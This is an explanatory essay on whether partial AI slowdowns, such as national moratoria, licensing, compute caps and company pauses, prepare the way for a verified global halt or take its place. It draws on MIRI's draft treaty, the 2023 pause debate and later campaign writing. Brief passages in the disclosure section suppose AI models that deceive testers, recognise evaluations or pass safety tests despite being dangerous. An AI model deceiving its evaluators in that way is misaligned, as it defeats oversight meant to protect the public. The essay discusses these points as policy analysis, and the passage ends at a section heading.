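# Partial AI slowdowns: steps toward a global halt, or substitutes for one

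## What a global halt and a partial slowdown are

A global halt is a binding, verified, worldwide stop to the development of AI beyond a set level, lasting until agreed conditions are met. No such halt is in force. The people who want one mostly fear superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work), and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it. A partial slowdown is any measure that slows or limits the development of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability reached so far) but falls short of a halt because it doesn't apply worldwide, doesn't fully stop development, or both.

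Some supporters of a global halt also want partial slowdowns, as steps toward it. Others think partial slowdowns make a halt less likely. Knowing what a halt would consist of helps in judging between these views.

### The working parts of a halt

A halt needs a legal prohibition with a threshold, an inventory of AI chips, monitoring of the data centres that hold them, a way to detect secret projects, enforcement, and conditions for lifting the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of fifteen articles that contains all of these. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods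 to cause human extinction.

The prohibition's limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. For a run between 10²² FLOP and the legal limit, a developer would have to report it in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

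These limits are below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May with the same thresholds, reports that about 30 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A halt on these terms would therefore restrict new training to less compute than GPT-4 used, while existing models stayed in use. The drafters set the limits low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

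The inventory covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the prohibition begins. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a training run that should be monitored, but would find a prohibited one impractical.

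Inspectors would check whether the chips in the declared facilities run existing models or train new ones. They would need physical access at first. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use and resist covert tampering by a state.

Secret projects are harder to detect. The drafters consider a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and they think intelligence services could probably locate one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The 16-chip rule therefore covers clusters far too small for satellites and power readings to reveal. Detecting those would have to rely on sales records, interviews with researchers, protected whistleblowers and short-notice "challenge inspections".

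Enforcement starts with a request for clarification, which the accused state must answer within five days, and escalates through extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility, whether or not the offending state had signed. The scheme's central weakness is that the council that rules on violations consists at first of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so it could not rule against either without that country's consent. Enforcement between those two would depend on what each was prepared to do alone.

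The conditions for lifting a halt are the least developed part of halt proposals. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solved problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open to debate. A public statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, was less detailed and called for broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

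The draft also restricts research, which the word "halt" might not suggest. A ceiling on computation alone would limit capability less and less as algorithms improved. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, or nine days on the 16 chips that the inventory ignores.

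The restrictions in a worldwide halt have to reach every country, including those that have not yet joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. But MIRI has also argued that a halt can work before every country has joined, provided that the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

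### Kinds of partial slowdown

A national moratorium suspends development within one country, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Licensing requires companies to get a regulator's permission before they train or deploy certain models. A compute cap legally limits the computation used for a model or for AI research. A waiting period requires a developer to wait a set time, for instance between finishing a model and releasing it. In a company pause, a developer stops some of its own work, alone or together with rivals. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

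The table takes each measure in its plainest form. Legislators can add parts to any of them.

| Measure | Parts of a halt it contains | Parts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| National moratorium | Prohibition with a threshold; enforcement at home; an end date or a condition for lifting | Chip inventory; monitoring of data centres; detection of secret projects; any hold on other countries |
| Licensing | A threshold; a regulator with powers over developers; some monitoring of licence holders | A prohibition that binds those who qualify; chip inventory; detection of secret projects; conditions for lifting a general stop |
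| Compute cap | A numerical prohibition; a reason to count chips and watch data centres | Limits on research into algorithms; detection and enforcement abroad; conditions for lifting, unless the law states them |
| Waiting period | A legal delay with a threshold and an end date | A stop to rising capabilities; chip inventory; monitoring of data centres; detection of secret projects |
| Company pause | A stop to some work, sometimes with a condition for resuming | Legal force; chip inventory; outside monitoring; detection of secret projects; enforcement |

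None of the five, in this bare form, includes a way to find secret projects in another country. A parliament or a company cannot create one alone, because it depends on what states allow each other to see. Domestic law can supply thresholds, regulators and, with some effort, a count of chips. These may carry over to a treaty, though the thresholds would probably have to change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that training thresholds in existing legislation set a precedent for international agreements, and that proposals for such agreements generally call for lower ones.

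A compute cap can also come close to a global halt if it applies everywhere, is set low enough and includes inspections. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes using a cap to impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

### The pause debate of 2023

The argument over partial measures goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including AI scientists.

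Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI in which nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend the letter's own proposal. People had signed the letter to show support for one of the stronger positions it was a compromise between.

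A brief pause drew three objections. Companies might need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, in which case the pause would change nothing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended. And the most careful developers would lose ground to the rest, because they were the most likely to comply. The benefit would be some extra time for safety research and political preparation.

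Conditional pauses came in two forms. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous and then stop for slightly less than the length of their lead. If China were two years behind, they would stop for a little under two years. But perhaps nobody knows where the danger begins or how long the lead is. In a "regulatory" pause, which David Manheim favoured, development would stop until governments had set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Today's licensing proposals developed from this idea. Critics replied that a deceptive enough system would pass the examination.

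Rob Bensinger defended an indefinite stop. Even on the sympathetic reading in *Pause For Thought*, it could last a few decades at most, because algorithms and ordinary computers would keep improving until people could train dangerous systems on almost any machine. Nora Belrose opposed pausing altogether. She expected leakage, in which restricted work moves to people who aren't restricted. She thought researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, or stay in their own country and train models remotely on hardware abroad.

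The debaters mostly compared these pauses as alternatives. Matthew Barnett came closest to asking whether one could turn into another. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering, and warned that a short AI pause might also last longer than intended. Barnett meant this as an argument against most pauses, but if the examples apply to AI, they give people who want a halt a reason for hope. Manheim doubted that every example applies, and was not persuaded that a policy would survive once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

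### Two effects and three positions

A partial measure can change the chance of a halt in two ways. Its capacity effect is how it changes readiness for a halt, meaning the chip registers, trained inspectors, legal powers and working contacts between governments that a halt would need. Its pressure effect is how it changes the strength of people's demand for a halt. A licensing law might increase capacity by giving a government its first team of AI inspectors, but reduce pressure by persuading voters that the problem is under control.

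A partial measure's effects on demand for a halt and on readiness for one have to be weighed together. Let *d* be the chance that demand becomes strong enough for governments to act, and *r* the chance that the machinery for a halt is ready if it does. The chance of a halt is then *d* × *r*. If, for illustration, *d* is 30% and *r* is 20%, that chance is 6%. Suppose a partial measure doubles *r* to 40%. If it also lowers *d* to 20%, the chance of a halt rises to 8%, but if it lowers *d* to 10%, the chance falls to 4%. A measure that doubles *r* reduces the chance of a halt only if it cuts *d* by more than half, which in this example means below 15%.

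A partial measure can raise or lower demand for a global halt, and it can also raise or lower the capacity to carry one out. For example, it may raise demand by making limits on AI look normal, but damage capacity by driving chips into places where inspectors cannot find them. The two effects are not independent. MIRI's *The Problem* proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the systems needed to shut down frontier projects or enact a general ban, without yet deciding to use it. MIRI hopes this will find broader near-term support than a ban, because a switch would also help with smaller accidents. If MIRI is right, capacity can grow before demand for a halt does.

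Three positions follow from different guesses about these effects.

- Partial measures are stepping stones: they build the institutions, verification tools and norms from which a halt can follow.
- Partial measures are substitutes: they relieve the pressure for a halt and settle the world into managed acceleration, a regime in which capabilities keep rising under rules that govern the speed and conditions.
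- A slower pace is the right goal in itself, and a halt is unnecessary or out of reach. This is the view behind the 2026 proposals for "pacing", among them the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes as a call for a global slowdown.

The second position, that partial measures get in a halt's way, differs from the simpler complaint that they are too weak. In September 2026 Andrea Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the extinction threat. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* had made a similar point in June about export controls and safety reviews before release. Both may be correct, but a measure that is far too weak can still lead toward a halt. Miotti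 welcomes one national measure, a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to champion an international ban.

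## The case that partial limits prepare the way for a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their fifteen-article agreement does not yet exist. Governments also lack most of the means to carry it out. Supporters of the stepping-stone view think smaller measures can help with both. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and writes that to get one "we will need some regulations along the way". He means light rules such as mandatory safety testing, published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers.

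Other supporters would start with far larger steps. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, sets out three phases in *A Narrow Path*. In Phase 0, individual countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions would keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue projects. In Phase 2, researchers would use the time to develop a science of intelligence and AI that stays under human control. Because Phase 0 already includes bans and licences, a safety-testing law that wasn't followed by stricter limits would be evidence against Dickens's version of the view but hardly any against ControlAI's.

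Four arguments connect partial measures with a halt. They rest on different premises, so one can fail while the others hold.

### Regulators and records must exist before a ban

A government can't enforce a ban on dangerous training runs if it doesn't know who could carry them out. Dickens infers that regulators will first need some way to monitor AI developers or their hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher apply the same reasoning to MIRI's "off switch". (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) The switch could have several levels, for halts of different lengths or of different activities, and they suggest that a version that works only inside the United States could be built first.

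Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls a similar idea "building the brakes". Governments would now acquire the ability to restrain AI, and would use it if the evidence of danger grew stronger. Carlsmith is less committed to a long halt than MIRI. He thinks a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

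The most detailed sequence comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to prevent autonomous, general AI that is smarter than people. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example in four steps:

1. The US government tells companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to start no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to follow, and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't.
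2. Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers must build in controls. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing.
3. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Data-centre operators report to it as well as to their own government.
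4. The chips report directly to the agency, and member states agree on limits that become law at home. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if that is safe.

Each step uses something that an earlier one supplied. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, for example, describes reported computing figures as the basis for the caps. But controls that suit one halt could miss most of what matters for another. The tools are built for Aguirre's caps, and MIRI's are a thousand times lower. A cluster running just below 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100 chips, would take about 32 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but only about 12 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

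ControlAI proposes that countries turn their existing AI safety institutes, which mostly study and test models, into independent agencies that license developers and prohibit dangerous capabilities. It is hard to assume such agencies would be independent in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials have reasons to protect local companies. During China's air-pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI treaty might similarly need a way to check compliance without relying on local officials.

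David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause in 2023, now argues that research, regulation and treaties complement each other. Research produces measurements and tools, regulation makes companies use them, and treaties address the temptation for each country to race ahead while others hold back. Audits and enforcement staff that a country puts in place for domestic reasons can also support a treaty. Manheim was answering the AI researcher David Krueger, who had written that stopping AI is easier than regulating it. Krueger agrees that stopping AI and regulating it needn't conflict, but he thinks a stop probably has to come before any regulation that would slow AI much, because competition prevents countries from regulating strictly.

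All this gives good reason to believe that a halt needs certain tools, but not that the partial measures on offer supply them. For example, a law that makes companies publish safety plans doesn't give the government a list of chips. Advance notice of large training runs looks closer to what a halt requires, but Dickens struggles to see what it would achieve alone. He grants only that governments would need it before they could restrict such runs.

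Some of the tools may not need to exist in advance, either. Barnett and Scher do not settle which parts of an off switch need long preparation and which governments could add at short notice. Under the timetable in MIRI's draft agreement, registering chips would take months and developing tamper-resistant ones would take years. This suggests that the case for starting early is strong for the hardware and much weaker for a register of chips.

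A halt also requires someone who wants to use the tools. Barnett and Scher call broad support among key decision makers the most difficult hurdle to building the switch. If there is only a 5% chance that demand for a halt becomes strong enough, even perfect readiness cannot raise the chance of a halt above 5%.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht cites the naval arms race that continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost and the good arguments against it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Designing a treaty early would not have created that opening. But if openings like this are brief, a government that waits for one before it starts training inspectors may miss it.

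### Disclosure could expose dangerous behaviour

Demand for a halt might grow if people saw AI systems do something frightening. Safety researchers call such an event a "warning shot" when it is serious enough to alarm governments but still leaves them time to act. Dickens expects more of these events to come to light if companies must publish their safety tests and the law protects employees who speak out.

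Whistleblower protection is also useful for verification. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes it because protected employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employer says about its work. MIRI's draft relies on protected whistleblowers to help find secret projects. A modest domestic law therefore provides part of what a halt needs, at least in countries where employees can trust the law to protect them.

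The argument about warning shots depends on more assumptions, because an AI system has to behave dangerously before it is too late and somebody has to notice. Dickens doubts that anyone should count on this, since there might be no incident or people might miss it. A model clever enough to kill everyone could also pass its safety tests, and current models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Barnett and Scher agree that an emergency could prompt serious efforts toward a halt, but only if humanity survives it.

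The UN brief warns that developers' reports about their own systems do not replace outside oversight. A company could satisfy a disclosure law without reporting a result it had never looked for.

People can draw different conclusions from even a clear warning. Suppose a company reports that its model tried to deceive its testers. Supporters of a halt would see a reason to stop, while a minister might see proof that the reporting law works and ask for better tests. Aguirre thinks the wish to stop would spread only through an intense education effort or a fairly large disaster caused by AI. On his view, disclosure would help mainly by giving material to people already arguing for a halt.

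### A first law might ease the way for a second

Passing one AI law may make a stricter one seem less radical to legislators. Dickens applies this argument to politicians in particular because he thinks most of the public already supports strong regulation. He briefly reviewed the literature, including research on whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one, and found it inconclusive. He can think of some weak laws that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Even where a strong law did follow, a shift in public attitudes may have caused both. Passing a weak law could also make a stricter one less likely, if legislators decide that the existing rules are enough.

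The legal scholar Peter Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, makes a more concrete argument, though he was not writing about a halt. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he defended New York's RAISE Act, since enacted, while it awaited the governor's signature. The bill required developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The state could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Salib expected other states to copy such a law, because copying is easier than drafting their own.

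Copying makes a rule more common without making it stricter. If all fifty states adopted the bill Salib described, developers would face fines and publish safety plans, but no state would have capped training. Copying also requires that states remain free to pass such laws. When Salib wrote, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he feared would leave the country with no law against AI disasters.

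Legislators could write the increase into the first law so that it doesn't depend on a second. For example, California could require developers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model will not cause serious harm in a given use. Outside reviewers could check these arguments, and developers would have to provide more evidence for more capable models. A developer that couldn't provide enough would have to stop deploying its model and, in time, stop training new ones.

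Carlsmith supports domestic safety cases, and thinks that developers who risk killing everyone should provide at least as much detail as nuclear plants and airlines do. But he explains why the system may not extend to rival countries. To judge an American safety case, an international body's staff might need to see the developer's most valuable technical secrets. The United States would assume that any Chinese staff would pass them home, and China would have the same worry about Americans. Leaked secrets could speed up illegal projects. A domestic regulator mostly avoids this problem because every company it examines answers to the same government. A halt that allowed no new development would also avoid it, since there would be no new models to approve. Success with domestic safety cases is therefore weak evidence that two rivals could run such a system together.

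### Restraint at home might persuade other countries

A state that asks others to stop may be more convincing if it has already limited its own companies. Carlsmith gives this some support from game theory. He suggests that the AI race may be closer to a "stag hunt", in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. He doubts that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

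His example has two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, perhaps because you trust your own safety work more. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. For simplicity, the table assumes that your country wins whenever it rushes.

| Risk of extinction | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 50% | 50% |
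| Your country holds back | 60% | 10% |

Rushing makes you slightly safer if the rival rushes too, but adds 40 percentage points of risk if it holds back. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, your risk from holding back is 60% − 50% × *p*, which is lower than the 50% risk from rushing whenever *p* is greater than 20%. So a country that cared only about survival could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably rush. A country that also wanted to win would need more confidence that its rival would hold back.

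On this model, a domestic limit helps if it persuades the rival that you may really hold back. Carlsmith thinks that where cooperation is possible, it becomes more likely the more credibly each side signals its willingness. But the rival must also fear superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may race whatever anyone else does, and it would see a rival's restraint as a chance to catch up. He also worries that badly designed limits could provoke a backlash or give authoritarian states an advantage.

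ControlAI wants a global prohibition but rejects some proposals for one country to act first. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They see no reason why China would follow, and they expect American companies to build abroad or put the money into better algorithms. To show how much algorithms can do, they cite an estimate that an equivalent of GPT-2, an early language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train, can be trained for about $73 today. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that nobody has to take a "leap of faith".

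Leahy and Alfour think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence without waiting for others, but they don't want it to give up the chips and current models that its army and economy use unless others do too. Aguirre's plan falls between these positions, since the United States would stop its largest training runs first but could resume them if other countries refused to join. How much any such step changes a rival's beliefs probably depends on how much the country gives up by taking it. A government gives up little today by banning a system that no company has yet built, so the ban may not reveal much about what that government would sacrifice later.

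### The cost of campaigning for weak measures

Campaigners who work on weak rules have less time for strong ones. Dickens thinks strong rules are probably the better use of that time, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction by themselves and superintelligence may arrive soon. He calls his arguments "far from definitive" and has some sympathy for people who put weak rules first.

Dickens also replies to the objection. He argues that publicly supporting RAISE or SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill, does not hurt any stronger bill, because neither competes with one. An organisation that spends most of its time on strong measures can issue a statement supporting the two bills with little effort, as many did. A few people may wonder why a group that wants a global halt is asking for transparency rules, but Dickens expects most to understand.

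Salib makes a similar argument about critics who oppose a decent state bill in the hope of a better federal one, which he thought Congress was unlikely to offer. But he compares a modest law with a worse law or none, so his argument can't settle how a group should divide its staff between a modest law and a campaign for a halt.

Dickens's reply works well for endorsements, which take an afternoon, but less well for a group that spends two years drafting a transparency bill and finding votes for it. There may be no stronger bill to compete with partly because the people who could have written one were busy with the weaker one. In Britain, though, supporters of a halt now have a stronger bill to work for, which Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. A British group that spends its year on a transparency law gives up time it could have spent on his bill.

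## The case that partial limits take the place of a halt

People who see partial measures as substitutes for a halt worry that weak measures waste time and, once adopted, can make a halt harder to win. A minister can point to a licensing law and say the government has dealt with AI, or a company can use its safety policy to argue that it is developing AI responsibly. Anyone who then asks for a halt has to explain why these measures aren't enough.

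Many critics of partial measures argue only that the measures are too weak to prevent a disaster, without claiming that they take the place of a halt. A person who thinks the measures are too weak can still vote for them.

### Insufficient or counterproductive

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), one of the best-known critics of the 2023 pause letter, explained that he hadn't signed it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. But he called a six-month moratorium "an improvement on the margin".

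Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years, roughly half the time between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023. A six-month pause would last one-sixtieth as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, the limit on computing power would fall as algorithms improved, and states would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

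In one passage, Yudkowsky comes closer to the view that partial limits take the place of a halt. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said that perhaps nobody should build such systems. He thought people who reacted this sensibly deserved to hear how bad things were, not to be told that a six-month moratorium would fix the problem. A small measure could do harm by giving alarmed people a reason to relax, but he didn't claim that the letter had done so.

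Miotti also argues that slowing down is not enough, because it would do nothing about the extinction threat. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raises a similar objection to Amodei's plan for transparency rules first and binding rules later. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second, harder law. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response to speeches at the United Nations in September, welcomes calls for pacing but also asks for practical solutions.

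A critic who calls a measure counterproductive has to argue that a halt is less likely with it than without it. In the earlier illustration, where a halt was 6% likely, a useless measure would leave that figure unchanged and a harmful one would lower it.

A weak measure can do harm if it delays a halt. According to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, governments can monitor the development of superintelligence today because it takes so much industrial equipment, but better algorithms and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. Suppose a government passes a disclosure law and waits four years to see how it works. Even if public opinion didn't change, a halt could become less likely because development would be much harder to monitor by then. But this counts against the law only if the government would otherwise have used the four years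 to seek a halt.

### Reassuring the public and legislators

Voters and legislators may stop pressing for a halt if they believe someone is already dealing with the problem. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026) describes a case where this might have happened even though no measure was adopted. Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. News outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a global pause. OpenAI then published a post that mentioned slowing development "when needed", and some people took that as a call for a slowdown too.

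ControlAI thinks the companies keep their statements vague deliberately, so they can express concern to people who fear AI and enthusiasm to investors without committing to anything. It advises campaigners not to count such statements as wins.

This argument is stronger against statements than against laws, because a licensing law may set up some of the machinery a halt would need, while a press release sets up none. If a press release lowered demand in the illustration from 30% to 25%, the chance of a halt would fall from 6% to 5%, with nothing to offset the drop.

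ControlAI's evidence is weaker than its argument. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, telling CNN that the company would keep building its technology. A reader on the forum LessWrong showed that the quotation cut his answer short. Clark went on to compare AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might want the option of slowing down. Anthropic had also promised to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results, though this is a much weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

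Another reader defended creating the option to pause later. People who expect AI to go well if companies take precautions could support preparing for a pause, but many of them would oppose starting one now. A campaign that accepts only an immediate pause loses their help in preparing for one. MIRI hopes to win similar support for its off switch.

Some people weren't reassured. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he doesn't think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, who wanted Congress to rein in the frontier laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. She evidently didn't think reining in the laboratories made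 a ban unnecessary. But both were already paying close attention. Reassurance would matter most among legislators who had read only the headlines. Experiments on whether small policies crowd out support for large ones are a better guide to how those legislators would react than a few quotations.

ControlAI also thinks Amodei, and possibly OpenAI's Sam Altman, may now speak out less against people who call for a pause, which would help its cause.

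### Making a halt look extreme

The clearest argument that a partial measure does harm is about company policies. In 2023 several AI developers and safety researchers were promoting "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe attacked these policies in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Connor Leahy is one of the two authors who later called a ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament".)

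Leahy and Gabe reported that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted such policies, called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said AI companies' supporters then used this framing against them in conversations with others.

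A politician who has to choose between a halt and nothing may choose a halt if the danger looks serious enough. Once a respectable group proposes partial limits, the same politician can respond to the danger without going nearly so far, and the halt becomes the most radical of three options.

But Leahy and Gabe couldn't observe how these conversations would have gone without scaling policies. Amodei opposed a moratorium and might have called it extreme anyway. The causation could also run the other way. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* suggests that people often reason as if the risk weren't real, even when they believe it is. Getting rid of advanced AI chips then seems too extreme to them, so they favour regulation. On this account, regulation is popular because a halt already looks extreme, so opposing regulation wouldn't make a halt look more reasonable.

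The effect also depends on how close the middle option is to a halt. A voluntary company policy makes a legal halt look like a large step. If a country had already banned its largest training runs, a global halt would look more like an extension of existing policy.

One commenter raised the "radical flank effect", in which a group with extreme demands makes moderate groups look more acceptable. If the effect applies to AI policy, people who call for a halt make licensing easier to pass. They would get the halt they wanted only if licensing then led to one, and whether it would is disputed.

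### Dividing the people who want a halt

Leahy and Gabe mainly criticized other people who worry about AI, claiming that many privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported scaling policies because a stop seemed infeasible. Politicians and investors therefore heard from many people who supported the policies and very few who supported a halt. Leahy and Gabe were told many times that they were in a minority. Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next person to speak up.

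They called this lying. A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the criticised organisations wanted a stop at all, because if they didn't, their silence was ordinary disagreement.

As in the $15 example, a group can support a transparency law and say in the same statement that it wants a global halt. Yudkowsky did much the same when he praised the people who signed the letter and then asked for something far stronger. The harm that Leahy and Gabe describe comes mostly from hiding a belief, so campaigners can avoid it without giving up the partial measure. This is harder if the group thinks that mentioning a halt would lose votes for the law.

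Supporters can also divide over money and attention. Alex Amadori of ControlAI argues in *The Three Filters*, a 2026 essay of his personal views, that any plan that gives way under competitive pressure is useless. He adds in a footnote that such plans are worse than useless if one counts the money and attention they absorb.

Amadori starts from the advantage superintelligence would give whoever first built and controlled it. Each developer fears losing to a rival, so each cuts a few corners on safety. Any single shortcut probably won't cause a catastrophe, and it brings the developer closer to winning, so it seems worth taking. Developers keep taking shortcuts until even the least careful of them is too frightened to take another. Amadori sees no reason to expect that point to be safe. He thinks the pressure to cut corners disappears only when every side knows that nobody is building superintelligence.

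The footnote mainly criticizes safety research that ignores the race and plans to win the race with a well-meaning company or country, rather than partial slowdowns. Amadori wants enough global coordination to "stop or slow down" progress. A slowdown that all the major powers joined and monitored could meet his test, but one in a single country, with no plan to bring in the others, would not.

A reader of *The Three Filters* on LessWrong used the argument against a ban, saying that a single secret project could defeat it. One reply was that governments that understood the danger would treat a secret project almost as a declaration of war and respond accordingly. Another was that, although a ban couldn't last forever, it might give people decades to work out what to do next.

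Opponents of a halt also complain about competition for attention. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, accepts that governments should test and approve powerful systems, but warns that talk of extinction may displace sober discussion of how to do it. Supporters of a halt and supporters of ordinary regulation each fear that the other's demand will crowd out their own. Both assume that public attention to AI is more or less fixed. If alarm about extinction brings in people who previously ignored AI, both demands could gain support.

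### Giving companies permission to continue

A company that follows an approved policy can present further development as something society has agreed to. As Leahy and Gabe describe the reasoning, if there is an acceptable way to keep building larger models that is easier than stopping, people will naturally prefer it.

ControlAI compares two kinds of lobbyist. The first denies that the company's products are harmful, and the government regulates the company. The second looks worried, promises to carry on "responsibly", and gains a reputation as a thought leader. ControlAI sees earlier versions of this in the campaigns for leaded petrol from the 1920s and tobacco from the 1950s.

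It also gives the example of OpenAI, which spent 2025 trying to override state AI rules. In spring 2026, OpenAI endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that ControlAI says would largely shield the company from liability. Such a law could do more to prevent a halt than one that is simply weak, because it gives developers a benefit they will want to defend. But that benefit comes from the liability shield, and legislators can require safety tests without including one.

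Another, more philosophical objection is that any rule with a threshold concedes that progress below it is acceptable. For example, a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP allows a training run at 10²⁶. But halts have thresholds too. MIRI's draft does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP and lets people keep using existing models. Miotti writes that ControlAI's draft American bill would prohibit superintelligence while other AI development for defence and competitiveness continues, so the objection applies to his own bill too.

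The objection is stronger against rules that set no ceiling. Under a scaling policy, a company that adds enough safeguards can build a more capable model, then add more safeguards and build another. A fixed cap on computation does block the largest training runs, although better algorithms weaken it every year. Yudkowsky's cap would fall over time, so it would allow less and less activity.

### Whether a ban is simpler than regulation

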